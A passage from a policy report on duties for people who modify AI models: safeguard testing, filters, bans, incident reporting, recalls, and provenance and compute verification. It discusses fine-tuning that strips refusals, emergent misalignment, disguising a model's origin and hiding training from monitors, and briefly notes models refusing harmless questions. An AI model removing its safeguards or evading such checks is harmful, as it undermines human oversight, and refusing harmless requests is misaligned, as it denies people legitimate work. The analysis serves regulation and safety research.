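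Published results also tend to overstate how long original developers' defences last. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers find that the best methods last several hundred steps. A safeguards duty would therefore work better if it required a result, such as a refusal rate within five points of the original model's, rather than a method. The modifier should have to confirm that result on the finished model.

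### Filters, restricted access and who can use them

A modifier who runs the model for customers can filter its inputs and outputs without changing its weights. Usually a smaller model checks each request or answer and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Suppose a travel company's assistant receives 100,000 ordinary messages and 100 harmful ones in a month, and would answer 20 of the harmful ones without a filter. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers would block 18 of those 20. If it also wrongly blocked 1% of the ordinary messages, 1,000 legitimate customer messages would go unanswered.

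That may still be worthwhile for overdose advice, and the company can reduce the annoyance by sending blocked customers to a person. An input filter does little about emergent misalignment, because the harmful answer may follow an innocent question. The mistakes with single letters are also a reason for caution about filters, since people use models like Llama Guard as filters, and a modified model may write in ways they weren't trained to recognize.

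Restricting access can reduce risk when attempts to restore a model's safeguards fail. A security company might keep its model on its own servers, give accounts only to trained staff, and run it in a closed test network where the code it writes can't reach anyone else's computers. The model is as capable as before, but fewer people can misuse it.

Which of these measures a law can sensibly require depends on the modifier's access:

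| Modifier's position | Changing the weights | Filtering | Restricting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an open-weight model on its own servers | Any method | Inputs and outputs | Full control |
| Publishes modified weights for download | Any method, before release | Can supply a filter, but users can remove it | Only by vetting people before they download |
| Uses a closed fine-tuning service | Can add safety examples; penalties only if the service offers them | Can filter its own product but not change the developer's filters | Controls its own product only |
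| Changes only prompts or scaffolding | None | Inputs and outputs of its own product | Controls its own product only |

A filter on the modifier's website does not restrict someone who downloads the weights. If a modifier who publishes weights has raised the risk, the duty has to be to repair the weights or not publish them. Even then, a downloader can remove a good repair by fine-tuning the model. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers cannot make people who modify open weights use protective training or repairs. A law could oblige those people directly, but governments would have much the same difficulty making them comply.

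The most useful duty for the customer of a closed service may be to report a failed safety test to the developer and stop using the model until the developer responds. Holding the customer responsible for filters that only the developer can change would be unfair and wouldn't make the model safer.

### Bans on particular modifications

A government can instead forbid a modification or a type of product outright. Williams and colleagues give the example of a ban on fine-tuning with data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Such a ban doesn't depend on a test that detects the danger or a repair that works. But it can be too broad. Taken literally, this one would stop a hospital from fine-tuning a model on its procedures for handling radioactive tracers.

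The EU has taken the product approach to sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has forbidden anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or alters realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

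These bans are partly duties to add safeguards. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, against such material. A general image generator with adequate safeguards can therefore stay on sale, but an app built to undress people can't. Before the EU adopted the bans, the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued for exempting systems with adequate safeguards and warned of side effects on open-source AI.

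The bans apply to AI systems rather than models, which leaves a gap for modifiers. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to depict a particular woman and posts only the adapter has arguably published part of a model. The ban clearly applies once a company builds the adapter into an app. In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues urged the EU in *Targeted and Ignored* to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans may settle some of this. They are open for public comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

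The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, still a proposal in early 2025, would criminalise AI models themselves if they are optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to Williams and colleagues. Because the offence is criminal, the penalty would fall on a person, and the offence could apply to someone who modifies a model at home and never offers it as a product. It is much narrower than the EU's bans because it doesn't cover sexual images of adults.

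Banning "nudification" sites does not by itself take them offline. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU the day after its ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, but Shultz and colleagues found that most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore, and their operators are unlikely to comply voluntarily.

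### Legitimate reasons to remove refusals

Hardly anyone needs a model that makes child abuse images, but many people have good reasons to want one that discusses poisons or cyberattacks. Toxicologists have to ask about lethal doses, and security testers need a model that will write exploits so they can show clients that a flaw is real. Models also refuse harmless questions that look dangerous, often enough that XSTest, a public safety test, includes 250 such questions.

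Some safety research requires unsafe models. To choose the conversations that worked best against misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues had to train misaligned models, and OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become. A general ban on weakening safeguards would have stopped both. The AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act). A university lab may qualify, but a security firm with paying clients probably does not.

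Still, none of these people has to give the model to everyone. The toxicologist's hospital can give clinical staff an unrestricted version and keep the refusals in the version that patients use. A security firm can tell an authority which base model it changed, what it removed and who has access. That takes perhaps an hour and gives the authority someone to call if the model leaks.

Restricting access can shut out independent researchers, who often lack an employer to vouch for them, and hobbyists who just want a model that will write violent fiction. It also makes a modified model harder for others to check than if it were published. And restricting one more copy achieves little if an equally capable "uncensored" model is already free to download.

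A modifier's duties could reasonably depend on the original developer's safety case. If the developer showed that the model was safe enough even without refusals, a modifier who removes them should only have to label the model honestly. If the case depended on the refusals, the modifier should have to notify an authority and keep the weights private. For older models with no safety case, regulators would have to use a capability threshold instead, and they would sometimes set it too high or too low.

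### Unaware, aware and malicious modifiers

A safeguards duty mainly affects *f* in the yardstick *N* × *r* × *d* × *f*, the share of detected problems that someone fixes. Its value varies so much among modifiers that a single average would be misleading. The figures below are invented and refer to 100 risky modifications by each group.

Suppose that 60% of unaware modifiers comply with a testing duty and the tests detect 70% of the problems. If only 40% of those who find a problem would repair it voluntarily, testing prevents about 17 of every 100 cases. A duty to repair that raised the 40% to 80% would double the number prevented to about 34. These modifiers never wanted a less safe model, and methods such as mixing in safety examples are often a small burden for them.

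Aware modifiers already know about the risk, so *d* is 1. If the duty required them to restore the refusals they had deliberately removed, perhaps 10% would comply, and if 80% of repairs succeeded, the duty would prevent 8 cases. If it instead let them keep the model but required them to restrict access, half might comply, and the same success rate would prevent 40 cases. The second estimate is plausible for security firms but far too hopeful for people who post "uncensored" models, because their aim is to share them.

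Malicious modifiers also know what they have done. If 5% of them comply and a tenth of those actually repair the model, the duty prevents one case in 200. A ban at least gives the police and model hosts grounds to act against the others, once somebody finds them.

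## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

Some faults appear only after thousands of people have used a model in ways that nobody tested. A monitoring duty would require modifiers to keep watching for such faults, and a reporting duty would require them to disclose what they find. Williams and colleagues combine the two, with modifiers reporting safety incidents to the original developer, an authority or both. The EU already requires reports from providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk, but for nearly all modifiers the duty is only a proposal.

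Incident reporting has two justifications. A quick report can limit a harm already under way, and reports collected over several years might show which modifications are dangerous. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) similarly describes reports on high-risk systems as an early warning of harmful patterns, and adds that reporting makes providers accountable. A report that stops a chatbot from giving a second patient the wrong dose is worth having even if nobody studies it, but more evidence is needed that collected reports would show which modifications are dangerous.

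### What a modifier would watch

A travel company that runs a modified model would look for misuse, such as someone using its booking assistant to write phishing emails, and for failures, such as dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question. The assistant's behaviour can also change without any change to the weights, if the company edits the system prompt or customers start asking new kinds of question.

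Updates to the base model also affect monitoring. A company that has only written a prompt may find that the developer's service now runs a newer version under the same name. A model fine-tuned from downloaded weights doesn't change when the developer corrects a fault in the original, so whoever fine-tuned it has to notice the correction and act on it.

Reading random answers is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose the company's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and one in 10,000 is dangerous. If staff read 500 answers chosen at random, they have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the ten dangerous ones. A filter that flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of the rest would give them about 1,009 answers to read, nine of them dangerous. But a filter can miss entire kinds of failure, so the company still needs to read some answers at random and give customers a way to complain.

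If the company usually gets four complaints a week, random variation alone would produce ten or more in about 0.8% of weeks. Ten complaints in a week are therefore worth investigating, although a company that checks every week has about a 35% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The company can also repeat its release tests every week and after every change, and a basic refusal test costs very little to run.

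When the company learns of a failure, it should save the conversation, the prompt and the exact model version before repairing anything. Samwald and colleagues warn in the EU code that this kind of information is often scattered and may be gone by the time a company learns of an incident. The company can then check whether the failure recurs. While it looks for the cause, it can block a topic, go back to an earlier version or shut the assistant down.

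### Running a service and releasing weights

How much of this a modifier can do depends mostly on where the model runs.

| What to watch | Modifier runs the model as a service | Modifier publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Can inspect requests and close accounts | Sees only what becomes public |
| Failures | Can use filters, samples and complaints | Depends on users to get in touch |
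| Changed behaviour | Can retest the live product | Can retest its own copy, but not other people's versions |
| Base-model updates | Can move every customer to a repaired version | Can post a repaired version, but old copies remain in use |

Download counts don't show how people use a model, but somebody who publishes weights can still search public sources for signs of trouble. Samwald and colleagues suggest checking software repositories, known malware, forums and social media, and offering anonymous reporting channels or paying people who find faults. These suggestions are for providers of models with systemic risk, and most would be too much for a hobbyist. A hobbyist could reasonably give a contact address, read the messages and add a warning to the model's page when a reported problem is confirmed. An account with hundreds of models could use one address for all of them.

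Customers of a closed fine-tuning service can monitor their own products, while the developer may monitor activity across the whole service. The developer is more likely to notice that 30 customers have the same problem, but a customer is more likely to know that a harmless-looking answer was wrong.

### One report from detection to repair

In a hypothetical case, a clinic has fine-tuned an open-weight model to answer patients' questions. On Monday the chatbot tells a patient to take twice the correct dose of a heart medicine, and the patient ends up in hospital. A nurse there reads the conversation on the patient's phone and calls the clinic.

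That afternoon the clinic blocks all questions about doses and saves the evidence. On Tuesday it removes the patient's details from the question and asks both its own model and the original 50 times each. Its model gives the wrong dose 20 times and the original 18 times, so the fine-tuning probably didn't cause the fault. If the original had answered correctly every time, the clinic would have suspected its own data and would mainly have needed to warn people using its version.

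The clinic sends a full report to the authority. It sends the developer the question, the wrong answers and the version number, and asks the host to put a notice on the original model's page. It also calls two partner clinics that use its version. The developer repeats the test, finds that the model confuses two medicines with similar names, and releases a corrected model. The host then messages everyone whose model card lists the faulty version as its base, and these developers try the question on their own models.

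The host's message matters because warnings get lost when modifiers pass them along from one to the next. If each modifier forwards a warning 70% of the time, it gets through three links in 34% of cases (0.7^3). A host can contact all listed modifiers at once, though it will miss private fine-tunes and models whose cards don't name their base model.

Modifiers who copy a model's weights also copy any faults in them, and a later correction to the original model doesn't reach their copy. The clinic has to fine-tune the corrected model and test it again. If it had trained a LoRA adapter, somebody would have to test the adapter with the new weights to find out how it behaves. Software companies had an easier version of this problem in December 2021, when a serious flaw came to light in Log4j, a free logging component used in many programs. The maintainers soon released a fix. Many companies first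 had to find out which of their products contained Log4j, but they could then usually install an update, whereas a modifier may have to repeat the whole modification.

For the report itself, the clinic could follow the EU code. Under the code, an initial report covers:

- the dates, the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement
- what the company has done and what it thinks the authority should do

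A root-cause analysis can follow later, with any related patterns or near misses. A modifier should also report the base model's version, the type of modification and whether the base model fails in the same way. Without those facts, the authority can't tell whether to warn one clinic or everyone who uses the base model.

If the model has systemic risk and its developer follows the code, the clinic's message could also lead the developer to reopen its risk assessment. Samwald and colleagues list serious incidents and near misses, including those involving "a similar model", among the possible reasons for updating the case that a model is acceptably safe. But no rule for general-purpose models would have required an ordinary clinic to send that message. The chatbot might count as a medical device, and device law has its own reporting rules.

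### Rules and deadlines

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and systems. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission published a form for these reports that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The voluntary code gives these providers a deadline in days, which the Act does not.

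The Act itself sets the deadlines for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 73*). Here are the EU rules beside those of the two American states.

| Rule | Who must report | Latest first report | Modifiers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The few who become providers of such models |
| EU code | Signatories with such models | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | The same few, if they sign |
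| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious incidents | Anyone who becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even by changing only a prompt |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost none |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Almost none |

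After the first report, signatories to the EU code must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For a modifier, that would include retraining the only copy of the faulty model. The national authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

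It is not entirely clear whether the duty in Article 73 already has any practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main requirements for those systems, but did not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. The duty may therefore have formally applied since August 2026, but it is hard to see which systems it could cover until the classification rules apply.

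The same regulation changes where some reports go. A company that builds a high-risk recruitment system on another company's model reports to the national authority. If it has modified the model so heavily that it becomes the provider of both the model and the system, it reports instead to the AI Office, which passes the information on.

Deadlines also start at different times. Suppose someone dies on 1 March because of a high-risk system, and the company using it finds out that day. Under Article 73, the system's provider should report the death by 11 March. If the developer of the underlying model has signed the code and learns of its model's involvement only on 20 April, it has until 30 April to report. A developer that releases open weights may never learn that its model was involved, so its ten-day period may never start.

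SB 53 covers a narrower set of events, which it calls "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They also include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, though the original developer must report those cases. A modifier can report voluntarily through the law's channel for members of the public. The injury to the clinic's patient would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

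What counts as a serious incident is disputed in Europe too. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the threshold is hard to assess consistently, and Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* says the code leaves the reporting criteria open. All of these rules also mostly apply only after harm has occurred. If a bank finds that fine-tuning has destroyed its chatbot's refusals, but nobody has been hurt yet, it generally has no serious incident to report. Loss of refusals is the best-documented danger of modification, and a duty to report near misses would capture it much earlier.

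### What incident reports can teach

Aviation offers good evidence that sharing reports could prevent accidents. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry.

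A modifier who repairs their own model and tells nobody is in much the same position as United. But aviation authorities know roughly how many flights there are, and investigators can usually identify the aircraft involved, whereas nobody knows how many modified models are in use. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports, which seldom mention whether the model had been modified.

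Counts of reports can be misleading when some groups report a larger share of their incidents than others. Suppose that medical fine-tunes cause 10 incidents in a year and "uncensored" models cause 200. If clinics report half of theirs and the users of uncensored models report 1%, the authority receives five reports about medical models and two about uncensored ones. It would conclude that the medical models were the bigger problem, even though they caused a twentieth as many incidents.

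Incident reports are more useful for finding a hazard than for measuring how common it is. Once an authority has several reports about medical fine-tunes of one model, a laboratory can test for the fault by fine-tuning that model on similar data, with and without the suspect examples. This works only if the reports describe the modification and somebody has kept the weights.

Learning from an incident includes checking whether the fix worked, as well as finding the cause. *Appendix E. Assessing the impact of actions to address incidents' root causes*, from the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, covers a sample of 16 action plans that Australian health services wrote after serious incidents. It identifies two incidents in which the services used relevant measures to check whether their actions had worked. The appendix presents only a selection of the measures, so it does not give a success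 rate for hospitals. It does suggest that an authority can have many reports and planned remedies and still not know what helped. For models, the check could be as simple as asking the repaired version the original question.

I would therefore put more weight on stopping current harm than on the hope of a reliable ranking of dangerous modifications.

### Missing reports and duplicates

The most obvious objection to a reporting duty is that modifiers won't report. They may not notice an incident, may not know whom to tell, or may expect a lawsuit. Malicious modifiers won't report themselves. The EU code addresses the fear of blame by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It also requires signatories to tell modifiers about any direct channels for reporting. An authority could go further and protect people who promptly report honest mistakes. Penalties for failing to report may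 also help, but an authority would first have to discover the incident.

An authority can find a fault shared by many modified models even when most incidents go unreported. Suppose 40 modifiers use the same faulty base model and each sees one incident, which looks like bad luck. If each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the authority has about a 92% chance of receiving at least two reports. Two similar reports that name the same base model may be enough to justify a test, but they would be almost no help in estimating how many people had suffered harm.

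Duplicate reports can also be a problem. The clinic, the developer, the host and the patient might all report the same overdose, which could then be miscounted as four incidents. A shared incident number would mostly solve this. The EU also limits overlap between laws. For certain high-risk systems that already fall under equivalent reporting rules, or are medical devices, Article 73 requires notification only of infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Under the code, a company can include several similar incidents in one report. Removing every duplicate would be a mistake, though, because the developer may know something about the cause that the clinic doesn't.

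### Private conversations and trade secrets

A clinic can't investigate a conversation it has deleted, but keeping every conversation creates a store of intimate details that someone could steal or misuse. Teichmann notes that the AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. He calls for joint guidance from AI and data-protection authorities on the personal data in those logs.

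A lighter duty for ordinary modifiers could let them delete most conversations within days. The travel company could keep the 1,009 flagged answers and a random 500, together about 1.5% of the month's total. This would lose some evidence, especially of slow changes and of harmful answers the filter didn't recognise. Keeping simple counts for longer, such as weekly refusals and complaints, would recover some of that evidence without storing anyone's words. Samwald and colleagues also suggest logging methods that preserve privacy, but a small company may not be able to build them.

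A full incident report could reveal trade secrets, such as the modifier's customers, training data or methods, which is a bigger problem when the original developer is also a competitor. The modifier should be able to give those details to the authority and send the developer only the information needed to reproduce the fault. If the original model fails on the same question, the developer needs no information about the modification. If only the modified model fails, the developer may need more information, but a neutral evaluator could examine the modified model instead.

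Developers have their own reason to keep quiet, because people can use a detailed warning about weak safeguards to defeat them. Software companies often repair a flaw before publishing the details. Signatories to the EU code may delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase systemic risk. Delay works well for a hosted model that the developer can repair in the meantime, but the old version of an open-weight model will still be vulnerable when the details come out. The developer may have to tell modifiers that a version is unsafe and give the method of attack only to the few who need it for testing.

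### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting back or disabling what people already have. A modifier who runs a service can do both within minutes by switching the model off. On a closed fine-tuning service, the developer can do the same by cancelling the customer's access key, as Williams and colleagues mention.

A modifier who has published a model's weights can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The host can delete its files, but each download is a complete working copy that can run without an internet connection. The modifier therefore can't switch it off, and usually doesn't know who has it.

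A partial recall also reduces risk less for a model than for a product such as a car, because anyone who still has the model can repost it. If 95 of 100 people delete their copies, any of the other five can post the model again, and there may be 100 copies within a day. A host could block files identical to the one it removed, but quantising the model produces a different file that behaves in much the same way.

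The EU code includes withdrawal and recall among the steps that a company must take "as necessary" when a model's systemic risk is unacceptable. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to order recalls, since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a model's weights are open, a recall order can stop the provider from supplying more copies and may lead honest businesses to replace theirs. If 600 of 1,000 businesses switch to a repaired version, that could prevent much accidental harm. But the warning may also make the recalled version more attractive to people who want a model without safeguards.

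Modifiers of capable models could monitor them before publishing the weights. Samwald and colleagues suggest safeguards that include expanding access gradually and holding back the weights at first. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial service with 30,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of producing it at least once, though somebody still has to notice it. A trial would be too expensive for many hobbyists and unnecessary for most of their models. But for a security firm about to publish a model that is very good at hacking, a few weeks' delay seems worth the chance to find a serious fault while the firm can still switch the model off.

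## Verifying what a modifier has done

Almost everything in a modifier's filings is self-reported, from the name of the base model to the refusal rate. An inspector checking them would ask which base model the modifier used, how much they changed it, whether they tested the version they released, and whether its safeguards still work. Researchers already have good ways to identify a base model, but measuring how much a modifier changed it is much harder, at least for small modifications.

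### Which base model did the modifier use?

Hugging Face lets modifiers name their base model but doesn't require them to or check what they enter. Research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) found that more than 60% of models on the site name no parent. If a developer found a serious fault in a base model, an authority would have to find many of the affected descendants itself.

An inspector who has the weights of two models can test very reliably whether they are related. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. The random numbers at the start of training largely determine which unit does which job, and fine-tuning hardly changes this. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the paired units are in the same position.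 Most are if one model was fine-tuned from the other, whereas the positions in unrelated models match no more often than they would by chance. The test gives a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values close to zero. One of the descendants had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount used for its base. The test also linked a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to Meta's Llama 2. It did not falsely match two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts.

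An authority checking thousands of models would not want to download them all. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that identifies a model's parent by reading only part of the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes on an ordinary computer. It found the right parent for all 13 descendants in their main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons. The test was small, so even if the comparisons were independent, the tool could still have a false-match rate of nearly 3% and miss one descendant in five.

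The tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model. For one merge of three models, it recovered the published proportions to within about one percentage point, though it needed a list of candidate models. It is less reliable at distinguishing closely related base models, such as two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and reports a tie when the evidence is insufficient. This matters for recalls because a fault may affect only one version.

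A similarity score is hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models. In July 2025 a group called the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the attention weights vary within each layer, compared the pattern across layers, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated pairs scored between about 0.3 and 0.7, but people argued over the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with that range. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from its public page, and no neutral party could rerun it. An authority that published its method and comparison models in advance could avoid much of this confusion.

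### Identifying a model from its answers

Inspectors often can't get the weights of a model that a company offers only as a service, but they can still send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its possible parent thousands of random snippets of text and count how often both predict the same next token. They then do the same with unrelated control models to learn how much agreement to expect by chance.

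Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 40%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/3,000 + 0.40 × 0.60/3,000) ≈ 0.013

so the gap of five points is nearly four standard errors. The suspect must be significantly closer to the possible parent than to every control, and the test adjusts its thresholds because each extra comparison is another chance of a fluke.

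Nikolić and colleagues tested two collections totalling over 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. They found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct. They needed 3,000 prompts per model, or about 500 if they chose the prompts carefully. Increasing the number of random prompts uncovered more descendants but also more coincidental resemblances. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. Two medical models from different developers may easily resemble each other more than either resembles a general chatbot, so an inspector checking a medical model needs other medical models as controls.

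The method also works poorly when the inspector queries the two models in different formats. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) gave chat models their usual conversation format and raw models plain text. The test then scored 0.556 at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.988 when every model received plain text.

One method for checking whether a model descends from another uses multiple-choice questions that the possible parent consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. A descendant often inherits the same mistakes. The inspector needs the parent's probabilities for each option to choose the questions, but needs only written answers from the suspected descendant. With 40 questions, each asked with the options in several orders, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%. The test covered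 770 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, and checking each suspected descendant took 38 seconds.

A 1% false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations. If an authority screened 10,000 models, of which 100 descended from a faulty base, it would find about 88 of the descendants and wrongly flag 99 other models, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the only basis for enforcement. A sensible authority would treat a match as a reason to ask for the weights or the training records.

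Models trained on similar data can also look as if they came from the same base model. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that models trained independently on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while models fine-tuned from the same base had only 0.39. Correcting for vocabulary differences lowered the scores to 0.35 and 0.33, which still wouldn't let an inspector tell the two situations apart.

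For image generators, the inspector can compare sets of pictures. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports a score of 0.92, on the same scale from chance to perfect, for deciding whether a model belongs to a given base model's family. But if two pictures in a set of eight came from another generator, the false-alarm rate rose to about 26%. An investigator collecting deepfakes from a website often can't be sure that one model made them all.

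A determined modifier may be able to hide a model's origin from any of these tests. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not test their methods against deliberate evasion. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to resist it. That test withstood the disguises they tried, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee. Tests of the weights also can't link a distilled model to the larger model it learned from, since the two share no weights. The lack of a match is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's origin than a strong match is.

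### How much did the modifier change it?

Under the EU's one-third test, an inspector has to check how much computing the modifier used. One formula estimates this as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The inspector can only partly check this estimate, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the number of tokens comes from the modifier's records.

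The European Commission also accepts an estimate from hardware use:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* the operations each could perform per second at full speed, and *U* the fraction of that speed they achieved. One of its examples is a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

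A cloud company's bills can confirm the chip-hours, so each formula can be used to check the other. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose fine-tuning should have taken about 2.4 chip-hours, has a bill for 5,000. At the same chip speed, 5,000 chip-hours would be about 8.9×10^21 FLOP, some 2,000 times the declared figure. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as running its customer service on the same chips or making many failed attempts. The European Commission doesn't require providers to count computing spent on evaluations or on experiments whose results they discard, so bills will usually come to more than the declared total. One cloud company's bills could come to less if the modifier also used its own machines or a second cloud company.

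Cloud companies have data on how customers use their machines, not only on what they are billed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes software that uses this data to classify jobs as AI training or something else. The software works well when customers cooperate, but it becomes less accurate when customers spread training across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

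Electricity use may be harder to disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a current sensor to the supply of AI chips and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary use. A monitor that had learned only the permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the monitor was learning what was normal, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault. The sensor's readings also don't show whose model the chips are training or on what data.

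These methods suit large projects. On the same assumptions about chips, Cursor's work on Composer 2 would have taken roughly 10 million chip-hours, which would be hard to keep out of a cloud company's records. Small fine-tunes would be easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses "compute accounting", in which an operator explains what its chips were doing for most of the time. If an operator of 1,000 chips left 1% of a month's chip time unexplained, that would be 7,200 chip-hours, enough for 3,000 fine-tunes of the size in the example.

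For a small fine-tune, the inspector could repeat the training, which would cost about $5 in the example. With the same base model, data, settings and random seed, the inspector should get the same weights, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The modifier would have to hand over the data, which a hospital may have good reason to refuse.

### Cryptographic evidence of training

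A zero-knowledge proof lets a modifier show that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the numbers in it. The modifier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights and data so that nobody can swap them afterwards. It then proves that each training step followed from the last. Much of each step consists of long sums, which the checker tests with random challenges. Each challenge halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For other operations, the modifier proves that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies these methods to a whole LoRA training step, from the model's prediction to the change in its weights.

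*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove which public base model and committed dataset a released model came from. The evidence for this system is weaker, partly because the paper doesn't seem to report the size of the model tested. The review of such systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the size as unreported.

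*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a training run without proving every step. The company running the training saves intermediate results and commits to them as it goes. Afterwards, the checker picks parts of the run at random, and secure hardware recomputes them.

| System | What it checks | Largest language model | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
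| *VeriLoRA* | Every LoRA training step | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every LoRA training step, the base model and the dataset | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| Jin and colleagues | Randomly chosen parts of a run | 14 billion parameters | 11–28% more training time, plus storage and the checks |

Proving a fine-tuning run may be practical despite the thousandfold slowdown, because fine-tuning is so cheap. At 122 to 249 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours on one chip, or about $70 to $140 at $2 an hour. The proofs cover only LoRA, and larger batches or longer texts would cost more, but a company with a valuable model could afford this. The method would be completely impractical for a project of Cursor's size.

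Spot checks take less work than checking a whole training run, but how well they work depends on what went wrong. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the cloud company running the training had skipped half the steps, checking 5% of the run would reveal it 99.3% of the time. If the company had replaced 10% of the training examples, checking a random 20% of the run would catch it only 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the places where data enters would catch it 98% of the time. They designed their system for customers who distrust their cloud company. An authority that distrusted the customer would need the cloud company to make the records and the customer to commit to the data before training.

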